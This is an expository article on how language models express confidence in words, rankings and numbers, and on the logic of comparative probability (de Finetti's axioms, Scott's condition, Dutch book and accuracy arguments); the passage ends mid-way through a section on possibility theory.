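# Verbal and ranked confidence in AI systems and its logical properties

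## Stating confidence in words, ranks and numbers

Verbal confidence and ranked confidence are ways of indicating how sure one is of a claim without giving a number. Calling a claim "likely" expresses confidence verbally, and saying that one is surer of one claim than of another ranks them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce both kinds of statement as well as percentages. When a chatbot expresses low confidence in an answer, it can withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. Philosophers, logicians and measurement theorists developed most of the theory about such statements before language models existed, to describe human belief. Much of the testing of language models against that theory dates from 2025 and 2026.

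Suppose someone asks a chatbot in what year the Eiffel Tower opened. The reply could take at least four forms:

- a percentage: "1889. I am 85% confident."
- a confidence word: "It was very likely 1889."
- a comparison: "I am surer that it opened in 1889 than that Gustave Eiffel drew the design himself."
- a plain assertion: "It opened in 1889."

All four favour 1889, but they differ in how much they convey about the speaker's confidence. "Very likely" gives a rough level but no number. The comparison doesn't give even a rough level, since a speaker can be surer of one claim than of another while doubting both. The plain assertion states no degree of confidence, though most readers will assume a fairly high one. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, classes plain belief, disbelief, certainty and degrees of confidence together as "doxastic" (belief-like) attitudes. He describes a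 prominent suggestion that ordinary talk of probability expresses degrees of confidence, so that someone who says they will probably go to the office expresses a confidence above 0.5 that they will. He adds that degrees of confidence may exist, and matter to the theory of rational choice, even if people rarely or never use the word "probability" to express them.

### Propositions, credences and probability functions

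A proposition is what a declarative sentence claims, and it is either true or false. "The tower opened in 1889" and "1889 was the year the tower opened" express the same proposition. One proposition entails another when the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. For example, the proposition that the tower opened in 1889 entails that it opened before 1900. A credence is a numerical degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it.

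A probability function assigns a number to every proposition in some collection and satisfies three axioms. No proposition receives a number below 0. A proposition that is bound to be true receives 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate numbers. (Mathematicians usually extend the addition rule to infinite lists of propositions, which makes no difference for a finite stock of claims.)

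A chatbot might divide its confidence about the tower as follows: 0.85 for 1889, 0.10 for some other year before 1900, and 0.05 for 1900 or later. Exactly one of these must be true, so the numbers have to add up to 1, and they do. The addition rule also fixes the credence in "before 1900":

P(before 1900) = P(1889) + P(another year before 1900) = 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95

Since the added term cannot be negative, "before 1900" cannot receive less confidence than "1889". By the same reasoning, a claim deserves at least as much confidence as any claim that entails it. This rule is called monotonicity. A chatbot that gave 85% to 1889 and 80% to a date before 1900 would break it. Confidence statements are coherent when a single probability function could produce all of them, and no probability function could produce those two.

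Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, justify reading a model's confidence as a probability partly by the Dutch book argument, which they trace to a 1926 essay by Frank Ramsey. The argument treats a credence as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose an agent is 85% confident that the tower opened in 1889 but only 80% confident that it opened before 1900. The agent would buy the contract on 1889 for 85 cents and sell the contract on "before 1900" for 80 cents, a net loss of 5 cents. If the tower opened in 1889, both contracts pay $1 and the payouts cancel. If it opened in 1900 or later, neither pays. If it opened in some other year before 1900, the agent owes a further dollar. The agent loses money in every case, and we can work this out without knowing when the tower opened.

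Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as they would be if a chatbot gave 95% to 1920, the wrong year, and 5% to all other years combined.

A confidence ordering ranks propositions by how confident an agent is in each, where A ≿ B means that the agent is at least as confident in A as in B. The ordering is representable if some probability function puts the propositions in the same order. An ordering without cycles may still not be representable.

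### What each scale permits one to infer

Percentages, words and rankings carry different amounts of information, and the standard vocabulary for the difference comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes can be made to the numbers without losing information. He later gave the name "absolute" to ratio scales with a natural unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, these include the scales for counting and for probability.

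| Scale | Familiar example | Harmless changes to the numbers | Inference about confidence that it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | Any change that keeps the order | More confident in A than in B |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | The step from B to A is larger than the step from D to C |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive number | Twice as confident in A as in B |
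| Absolute | Counting, probability | None | Confidence in A is 0.8 |

Saying that someone believes one thing twice as strongly as another makes sense only if their confidence has at least a ratio scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Vienna is Austria's capital at least twice as strongly as she believes that tomorrow will be sunny there. The need for a ratio scale is easy to overlook, just as it is easy to think that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30, even though the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention.

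A ranking alone supports much less. If three claims are ranked A, B, C from most to least confident, their credences could be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, or 0.99, 0.98 and 0.1. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether the larger gap is between A and B or between B and C, or whether C is more likely than not or very probably false.

Adding more claims to the ranking narrows the range. Comparing C with its denial settles whether C is more likely than not. Placing C among statements about a fair lottery with a hundred tickets ("one of the first 55 tickets will win") fixes the credence to within about a percentage point, provided the whole ordering is representable. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* traces the idea of explaining ratios of confidence by such comparisons to Bruno de Finetti in 1931. The paper also cautions that even if a theorem derives a unique probability function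 from an agent's choices, that function may not measure the agent's confidence.

Confidence words form an ordinal scale at best. "Almost certain" is above "likely", but English does not specify by how much. Stevens pointed out that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, whereas the median item stays the same under any change that preserves order. Researchers who want to average confidence words therefore have to supply the spacing themselves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt printed a probability range beside each, with "Likely" at 0.6 to 0.7. Because the model sees these ranges, its choice of "Likely" is weaker evidence about how it uses the word in ordinary prose. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement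 Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered five labels that ran from certainty to having no idea, and afterwards assigned each one a fixed probability.

### Four ways of obtaining a confidence value

An estimator is a procedure for obtaining a confidence value from a model. Four are in common use.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, though the request can be worded in different ways. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requests for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, from 0% to 100%, and from 0 to 10, as well as requests that used the word "confidence" instead of "probability". The model's answer is informative about anything beyond the text itself only if the model can introspect accurately and put the result into well-calibrated words, an assumption that Matta and colleagues state.

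One can also read confidence from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. If "1889" consisted of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its score would be √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A variant shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two words as the next token:

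confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The model doesn't have to write anything for this. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) first adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as those with a capital letter or a leading space, because a model treats them as separate tokens.

A third method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Matta and colleagues drew sixteen answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used each group's share as the confidence in that answer. If twelve of the sixteen answers were "1889", the confidence in that answer would be 0.75. The intuition is that "confident models should yield stable answers" (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025). Matta and colleagues note that agreement among samples estimates how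 often the model would produce an answer, and that it estimates the model's credence only if the two coincide.

Finally, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes in going from question to answer. What a probe measures depends on what it was trained to predict. Ghosh and colleagues took the internal state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, and trained the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning more than was usual for that model and type of question. Their probe therefore predicts disagreement among samples, which is different from what a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers would estimate.

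These procedures can give different values for the same model and claim because they measure different things. A model can write "1889" in all sixteen samples and still state 60% confidence when asked. It can also divide its token probability among "1889", "In 1889" and "March 1889", so that each wording looks uncertain even though all three give the same year. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 100 trivia questions with three further samples each. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, though these counts are small.

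Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only the text before the answer. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The order of the answers by score also changed, so a simple rescaling cannot explain the difference.

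Ghosh and colleagues measured how closely the estimators' rankings agree, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.086. Different ways of asking the models also barely agreed: a number from 0 to 100 had a correlation of 0.126 with the five verbal labels and −0.069 with a decision to answer or pass. In that decision, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored nothing, so answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The correlations are probably low partly because the stated numbers crowd near the top of the scale, which leaves little order to compare. The models were all from the Qwen2.5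 family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar split in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their stated confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, while probes on the same questions do so moderately well. A sentence such as "the model is 85% confident" is therefore incomplete unless it names the estimator that produced the number.

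### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually judge confidence values against the truth. One way is to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 85% confidence, 85% of them are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers. If a model gave 85% confidence to a hundred answers and seventy were correct, the gap for that bin would be 0.15.

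Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values, so it can be computed for words and rankings as well as numbers, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) needs an absolute scale because it treats each value as a probability.

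A researcher needs a list of correct answers to compute either measure, but can check whether confidence statements are consistent without one. For example, 85% confidence in 1889 and 80% in a date before 1900 are inconsistent whatever the correct year is, because 1889 is before 1900. The probability axioms determine exactly which percentages are inconsistent, but they can't be applied directly to "likely" or "surer of A than of B", which contain no numbers. What rules must confidence words and rankings follow, and do language models' statements follow them?

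## When a confidence ordering can be represented by a probability function

Only some rankings of claims agree with an assignment of probabilities. Suppose a chatbot has narrowed the year the Eiffel Tower opened to 1878, 1889 or 1900, the years of three Paris world's fairs. Each year is a state, meaning one complete possible answer to the question. A proposition corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, so "it opened before 1900" is the set {1878, 1889}. Three states give eight such sets, from the empty set (a contradiction, true in no state) to the set of all three (a tautology, true in every state). A complete confidence ordering ranks all eight. Besides A ≿ B, this section uses A ≻ B to mean that the agent is more confident in A than in B, and A ∼ B to mean that it is equally confident in both.

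### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti proposed a set of axioms that such an ordering should satisfy, which Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, sets out in modern form. With small changes of wording they are:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. An agent with a complete ordering has a view even on whether the tower is likelier to have opened in 1889 than copper is to double in price within ten years.
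- **Transitivity.** If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. An agent at least as confident in 1889 as in 1900, and in 1900 as in 1878, is at least as confident in 1889 as in 1878.
- **Non-triviality.** A tautology ranks above a contradiction. The agent is more confident that the tower opened in one of the three years than that it opened in none of them.
- **Monotonicity.** If A entails B, then B ≿ A. "Before 1900" ranks at least as high as "1889".
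- **Qualitative additivity.** If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A ≿ B exactly when (A or C) ≿ (B or C). An agent who is surer of 1889 than of 1900 is also surer of "1889 or 1878" than of "1900 or 1878".

Konek's list replaces monotonicity with a weaker rule, that no proposition ranks below a contradiction. Together with additivity, this rule implies monotonicity. If A entails B, let C be the part of B outside A. C ranks at least as high as a contradiction, and adding A to both sides of that comparison gives B ≿ A. Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, include monotonicity in their definition of a confidence order and treat additivity as an extra condition, which makes it easy to keep monotonicity without additivity.

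Any ordering that comes from a probability function obeys all five rules. Additivity holds, for instance, because adding C to both sides of a comparison raises both probabilities by P(C). It is harder to determine whether every ordering that obeys the five rules comes from some probability function.

### The five-state counterexample

De Finetti conjectured in 1951 that it does, at least when there are finitely many states. He was right for up to four states. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an ordering of the 32 propositions over five states that obeys every axiom and agrees with no probability function. Konek sets out the four comparisons in it that conflict. Reversing all four gives an equally good counterexample, which contains the following comparisons, where p₁ is the probability of state 1 and so on:

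| Lower confidence | Higher confidence | What the probabilities would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | p₄ < p₁ + p₃ |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄ |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄ |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅ |

Adding the first three inequalities gives

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ < 2p₁ + 2p₃ + 2p₄

and therefore p₂ + p₅ < p₁ + p₃ + p₄, which contradicts the fourth. The trouble is also visible without any algebra. States 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice in the left column and twice in the right, and states 2 and 5 each occur once in both. The two columns therefore have the same total probability whatever the probabilities are, yet every entry on the right is supposed to exceed its neighbour on the left.

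It is less obvious that a complete ordering can contain these four comparisons without breaking one of the axioms. One way to build such an ordering starts by giving the five states weights of 10, 18, 30, 39 and 58 and ranking all 32 propositions by total weight. This ranking obeys the axioms, since dividing each weight by 155 gives a probability. It agrees with the first three rows of the table by a margin of 1 each (39 against 40, 48 against 49, 68 against 69). It disagrees with the fourth, because {1, 3, 4} weighs 79 and {2, 5} weighs 76.

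No other proposition weighs between 76 and 79, so those two propositions are neighbours in the ranking and swapping them preserves transitivity. The swap also preserves additivity, which links a pair of propositions to other pairs by adding a state to both or removing a state from both. {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5} have no state in common to remove, and together they include every state, so there is none to add. The resulting ordering satisfies all five axioms and includes all four rows of the table.

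This agent's ranking contains no cycles and does not violate monotonicity or additivity. The inconsistency appears only when all four comparisons are considered together.

### Scott's condition and a test by linear programming

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a probability function to represent a complete, non-trivial ordering over finitely many states in which nothing ranks below a contradiction. The condition is that, for any two equally long lists of propositions, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, that contain the same number of true propositions in every state, if Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i, then Bᵢ ≿ Aᵢ for every i. An agent therefore may not rank every proposition on one such list at least as high as its counterpart on the other and at least one strictly higher.

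A representable ordering must satisfy this condition because the probabilities of the propositions on a list add up to the expected number of true propositions on it. If two lists have the same number of true propositions in every possible case, their probabilities have the same sum, so one list cannot have a higher probability at one position without having a lower probability at another. The table above violates the condition with n = 4.

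For complete orderings, Scott's condition also implies two of the earlier axioms. Transitivity follows from comparing the list A, B, C with the list B, C, A. Additivity follows from comparing the list "A", "B or C" with the list "B", "A or C".

Konek presents a geometric argument that the condition is also sufficient. Each comparison A ≿ B corresponds to accepting a gamble that pays 1 if only A is true, loses 1 if only B is true, and otherwise pays nothing. With five states, a gamble has five payoffs, so it can be represented as a point in five-dimensional space. The gambles the agent accepts, together with their combinations, fill one region of that space, and the gambles the agent rejects fill another. Scott's condition ensures that these regions do not overlap, so a flat surface separates them. The surface's coefficients, after rescaling, are the probabilities.

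Checking every possible pair of lists by hand would be hopeless, but there is a mechanical way of doing the same job. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities, so linear programming, the standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, can search for a solution. The only complication is that strict comparisons need a strict inequality. The usual device is to require each one to hold by a margin t and to make t as large as possible. For the four comparisons in the table, the problem is to maximise t subject to

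p₁ + p₃ − p₄ ≥ t
p₁ + p₄ − p₂ − p₃ ≥ t
p₃ + p₄ − p₁ − p₅ ≥ t
p₂ + p₅ − p₁ − p₃ − p₄ ≥ t

with no probability below 0 and all five adding up to 1. A comparison of the form A ≿ B would enter with 0 in place of t, and a tie would enter as an equation.

If the largest possible t is above 0, some probability function fits all the comparisons, and they are coherent. Here the four left-hand sides sum to 0, so 4t cannot exceed 0. The probabilities 1/16, 2/16, 3/16, 4/16 and 6/16 make all four pairs tie, so the maximum t is exactly 0. Without the fourth comparison, t can reach 1/3, when states 1, 3 and 4 each have probability 1/3.

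When no solution exists, the test also identifies a group of comparisons that cannot all be kept. It does this by finding weights for the comparisons that make them cancel out, using the constraint that no state has a negative probability if necessary. In the example, every comparison gets a weight of 1. The weights do not determine which comparison the agent should give up.

The test works on any finite set of comparisons, including a few taken from a chatbot's answers, even if the ranking is incomplete. The main practical limit is the number of states. Ten logically independent claims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, each with its own unknown probability. A computer can handle that easily, but thirty such claims have more than a billion combinations. Logical relations between the claims reduce the number. Without these relations, the test can detect only cycles, because any acyclic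 ranking of just the claims themselves is coherent.

### One ordering, many probability functions

A representable ordering usually agrees with many probability functions. In the following table, two different sets of credences for the world's fairs put all eight propositions in the same order.

| Proposition | First credences | Second credences |
|---|---|---|
| 1889, 1900 or 1878 | 1 | 1 |
| 1889 or 1900 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
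| 1889 or 1878 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1900 or 1878 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1889 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1900 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1878 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of the credence in 1889 to the credence in 1900 is about 1.14 in the first column and 1.5 in the second, and the ordering fits both equally well. Any credences represent the ordering if they put 1889 above 1900 and 1900 above 1878, with 1878 above 0 and 1889 below one half. The credence in 1889 can therefore be anything between one third and one half.

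Ties can leave only one probability function that represents a confidence ordering, even a small one. The undated paper *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with four states in which the agent is equally confident in states 2, 3 and 4, and exactly as confident in state 1 as in "2 or 3". State 1 must then have twice the probability of each of the others, so the only possible probabilities are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

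The statistician Leonard Savage found a more general way to obtain a single function in 1954. He assumed, in addition to the other rules, that the agent's ordering is very rich. Whenever A ≻ B, one can divide all the possibilities into finitely many cells so small that adding any one of them to B still leaves it below A. Repeated tosses of a fair coin supply cells of this kind. Their sequences serve the same purpose as the tickets in the hundred-ticket lottery described earlier, and longer runs of tosses narrow the range of possible credences towards a single number. (Whether that number describes anything about the agent beyond its ordering is a separate question.)

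Under Savage's assumption, de Finetti's axioms are sufficient for a probability function to represent the ordering, and that function is unique. An agent with the five-state ordering above therefore could not extend it to an ordering as rich as Savage's without breaking one of the axioms. However, no finite set of states is rich enough, because it would contain a state that the agent takes seriously and that cannot be split into smaller cells. The agent then has to compare infinitely many propositions, which makes completeness an even stronger demand.

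Konek describes a related result from 1976 by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, who extended the ordering from propositions to quantities. For example, a travel agent may expect more customers to choose Hawaii than Acapulco without having a figure for either. Suppes and Zanotti showed that an ordering of propositions is representable exactly when it is part of a well-behaved ordering of quantities, in which adding the same quantity to both sides never changes a comparison. The five-state ordering fails because the left and right columns of its table contain the same number of truths in every state, and the agent would have to expect that number to be smaller than itself.

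### Incomplete orderings

For many pairs of claims, most agents have no opinion about which is likelier. Konek's example is someone who has no view on whether copper is likelier to pass one price in a future year than nickel is to pass another. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, calls such propositions incomparable for the agent, and stresses that incomparability is the absence of a comparative judgment. It therefore differs from a tie, where the agent judges the two propositions equally likely.

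Suppose an urn holds nine balls. Three are red, and the other six are black or yellow, with at least one of each. An agent who knew only this might decline to say whether a ball drawn from the urn is more likely to be red or black. If the agent were instead equally confident in the two, it would have to be less confident in black than in a fair coin landing heads, because red has a chance of one third. An agent with no view about black can leave that comparison open too, because up to five of the nine balls might be black.

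A set of probability functions can represent such an agent, but a single function cannot, because any two numbers can be compared. The agent is at least as confident in A as in B when every function in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. The propositions are incomparable when some functions give A the higher probability and others give B the higher probability. For the urn, a natural set has five functions, one for each possible number of black balls from one to five. All five assign 3/9 to red and 6/9 to "black or yellow", so the agent is more confident in "black or yellow". The probability of black ranges from 1/9 to 5/9 across the set, so red and black are incomparable.

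An agent's incomplete opinions can be free of conflict and still not be representable by a set of probability functions. Konek imagines someone who thinks a car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely to be behind door b than door c. This person makes no other comparisons, apart from ranking the contradiction lowest and the tautology highest. Many probability functions agree with all of these opinions, but they all also make "a or c" likelier than "b or c", and the person has no view on that. Representation by a set of functions requires an agent to draw such consequences. The exact condition is a variant of Scott's. Suppose that adding k copies of A to the list A₁ to Aₙ, and k copies of B to the list B₁ to Bₙ, produces two lists that always contain equally many truths. If Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i, then B ≿ A.

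Linear programming can find these consequences too. One minimises P(A) − P(B), instead of maximising a margin, subject to the comparisons the agent has already made. If the minimum is 0 or more, the agent is committed to A ≿ B. For the three doors, the minimum of P(a or c) − P(b or c) is 0. The difference P(a) − P(b or c) can range from −1/3 to 1, so the agent is free to rank those two either way or not at all.

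A researcher who asks a chatbot for a dozen comparisons gets an incomplete ordering by design, so the comparisons nobody requested should not count as failures. The researcher should instead check whether the dozen are coherent. A prompt that forces a choice between two claims will produce a ranking whether or not the model had one, so complete answers are weak evidence that any underlying ordering is complete.

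Konek collects several reasons to think that leaving comparisons open is not a defect. Real people do it constantly, sparse or unspecific evidence may justify nothing more definite, and a complete ordering is always more informative than the incomplete one it extends, so completing the incomplete one can amount to claiming information one does not have. Liu (2022), in *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*, similarly points to cases where a lack of robust statistics leaves it indeterminate which of two events is more probable.

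Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The Case for Comparability*, argue that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle of comparability, meaning that for any two things the expression applies to, one is at least as tall, good or likely as the other. If they are right, any two claims that have a likelihood can be compared in likelihood. But an agent would still be free to form no judgment about which is likelier, so its ordering of judgments could still have gaps. The case for treating completeness as a rule of rationality is therefore weak. Eva calls completeness controversial but standard, and does without it.

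### The betting argument

The Dutch book argument described earlier does not directly show why an agent should obey the remaining rules, because it uses the prices at which an agent would buy and sell contracts, and a ranking alone does not determine prices. But a ranking does suggest preferences between bets. An agent who is surer of A than of B will presumably prefer a contract that pays $1 if A is true to one that pays $1 if B is true. Savage even defined comparative confidence by such preferences.

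This is enough for a trader to take money from the agent with the five-state ordering. Suppose the agent owns four contracts, one on each proposition in the left column of the table: {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. The trader offers to replace each contract with the one beside it in the right column, for a fee of one cent. The agent prefers the contract on the right every time, so if the preference is worth a cent, the agent accepts all four offers. Before the trades, the contracts would together have paid $2 in states 1, 3 and 4 and $1 in states 2 and 5. After the trades, they pay the same amounts, so the agent has lost four cents whichever state occurs.

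Icard (2016), in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, gives a similar argument, which he distinguishes from both the classic Dutch book argument and the "money pump" argument against cyclical preferences. One option dominates another when it does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. Icard proves that an agent's preferred acts leave the agent systematically susceptible to dominance if and only if no probability function can represent the agent's comparative judgments. The argument therefore supports Scott's condition in full, not just de Finetti's axioms. It does not support completeness, because an agent who makes few comparisons, all of which fit some probability function, is not open to this kind of loss.

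One can object to the step from confidence to bets. Konek mentions agents in a state of nirvana, who are indifferent between all outcomes. Two such agents could differ in which claims they find likelier yet have identical preferences, and no trader could take money from either. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objects more generally that the Dutch book argument is pragmatic and so cannot justify the probability axioms as rules about belief. An agent who would lose money by following an ordering has a reason to avoid it, but not obviously a reason to think it wrong about what is likely.

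Defenders can reply that the money only illustrates an existing inconsistency. The agent regards each of four exchanges as an improvement, even though the four together change nothing. This reply assumes that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of its parts, and the urn example shows how one might deny this.

Suppose an urn holds a known number of red balls and a known number of other balls, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know how many balls would win. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961. If the preferences reflect confidence, they violate qualitative additivity, because red ranks above black but adding yellow to both reverses the order. If such a person held bets on black and on "red or yellow", a trader could charge them one cent to exchange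 the first for a bet on red and another cent to exchange the second for a bet on "black or yellow". Both pairs pay exactly $1 whichever ball is drawn, so the two cents are wasted. But the person can answer that the original bets are unattractive separately, because their chances are unknown, and perfectly safe together, so it was never reasonable to value the pair by adding up its parts. They would pay for either exchange alone but not for both.

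A defender of additivity could instead say that Ellsberg's subjects dislike unknown chances and are not surer of red than of black. This keeps the axiom but weakens the link between confidence and betting that the argument against the five-state ordering relied on.

### The accuracy argument

Joyce proposed replacing the threat of losing money with the aim of being close to the truth. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. If each credence is scored by its squared distance from 1 when the claim is true and from 0 when it is false, the total is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, which is more accurate. Joyce showed that, for measures of inaccuracy that meet certain conditions, whenever credences violate the probability axioms, there is a probability function that is at least as accurate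 in every state and more accurate in some.

Fitelson and McCarthy (2014), in *Towards an Epistemic Foundation for Comparative Confidence*, applied the same strategy to rankings. Raidl and Spohn explain how their measure works. Each pair of propositions earns penalty points according to how the agent ranks it and which of the two is true:

| The agent's judgment | Both true or both false | Only A true | Only B true |
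|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A ∼ B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An ordering's inaccuracy in a given state is the sum of its penalties over all pairs. One ordering dominates another if its inaccuracy is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Fitelson and McCarthy hold that a rational agent's ordering is not dominated.

Suppose an agent considers just two possibilities, that the tower opened in 1889 and that it opened in another year. The agent is as confident in 1889 as in a tautology, but more confident in "another year" than in a contradiction. If 1889 is correct, this ordering has no penalty points. If another year is correct, it has three points, two for ranking 1889 above the truth and one for tying 1889 with the tautology. Moving 1889 slightly below the tautology removes the point for the tie and adds none if 1889 is correct, so the original ordering is dominated.

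Fitelson and McCarthy did not find a set of axioms equivalent to the requirement to avoid domination, but they did find necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for meeting it. The definition of a confidence order already includes completeness, transitivity, non-triviality and monotonicity, so the argument assumes these and cannot justify them. Given these assumptions, avoiding domination requires that if B entails A, A ≻ B, and C is incompatible with A, then (A or C) ≻ (B or C). This is a form of additivity restricted to cases where one proposition entails the other. An ordering satisfies this condition and the assumed rules exactly when some Dempster–Shafer belief function represents the ordering.

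Dempster–Shafer belief functions generalise probability functions. They assign support to sets of states, and a proposition's value is the total support assigned to sets that lie wholly inside it. Probability functions are the special case in which all the support goes to single states. In the urn, each proposition's value can be the share of balls guaranteed to make it true. Red then gets more than black (3/9 against 1/9), but "red or yellow" gets less than "black or yellow" (4/9 against 6/9). The separate values for black and yellow add up to only 2/9, because four of the balls are guaranteed to be black or yellow but not guaranteed to be either colour in particular.

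In the other direction, Fitelson and McCarthy proved that an ordering is never dominated if it agrees with a probability function that gives every state a positive probability. The argument therefore requires an agent's ordering to be represented by some Dempster–Shafer function, and permits but does not require it to agree with such a probability function. Raidl and Spohn report that avoiding domination does not entail qualitative additivity, and that qualitative additivity, together with the other rules, does not entail avoiding domination.

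The ordering by guaranteed shares violates additivity but is not dominated. Suppose each colour had a probability of one third. The ordering agrees with these probabilities wherever they make one proposition more likely than another, since it places every pair of colours above every single colour. It differs from them only by ranking some equally likely propositions above others. Under this scoring rule, when two propositions are equally likely, ranking either one higher has the same expected penalty as a tie. No ordering can therefore have a lower expected total penalty under those probabilities. An ordering that dominated this one would have a lower expected total, so no such ordering exists.

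The same reasoning applies to the five-state ordering. If the states have probabilities 1/16, 2/16, 3/16, 4/16 and 6/16, the ordering departs from these probabilities only by ranking some equally probable propositions one above another. Since each state has a positive probability, no other ordering dominates the five-state ordering, and the accuracy argument does not rule it out, although the betting argument does. Eva accordingly describes the rules that Fitelson and McCarthy justify as significantly weaker than representability by a probability function.

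Raidl and Spohn doubt that even this much follows from a concern for accuracy alone. The penalties of 0, 1 and 2 come from a requirement that an agent who ranks propositions by some probability function should expect no other ranking to do better, and they think this requirement already biases the argument towards probability. They also question whether every pair of propositions should count equally, since a mistake about one pair may bring mistakes about related pairs. They construct a rival measure that rewards an ordering for ranking truths above falsehoods as well as penalising it for the reverse. The orderings that do best by this measure are those of ranking theory, a system developed by Spohn that rejects qualitative additivity. They conclude only that each account of degrees of belief has a plausible measure of accuracy that favours it, not that their own measure is better.

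## Orderings that follow possibility theory or ranking theory

Ranking theory does not satisfy qualitative additivity because it makes "A or B" exactly as plausible as the more plausible of A and B. The closely related possibility theory follows the same rule. Under a probability function, several unlikely alternatives can add up to something likely. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking theory in the 1980s as an account of belief and how firmly it is held. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed possibility theory from work that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1978.

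### Possibility and necessity

Suppose the Eiffel Tower might also have opened in 1867, the year of another Paris world's fair. There are now four states, which both theories usually call worlds. Possibility theory gives each world w a degree of possibility π(w) from 0 to 1. An agent gives 0 to a world it rules out and 1 to a world that would not surprise it at all, and at least one world must receive 1. A proposition is as possible as its most possible world:

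Π(A) = the highest π(w) among the worlds where A is true
Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

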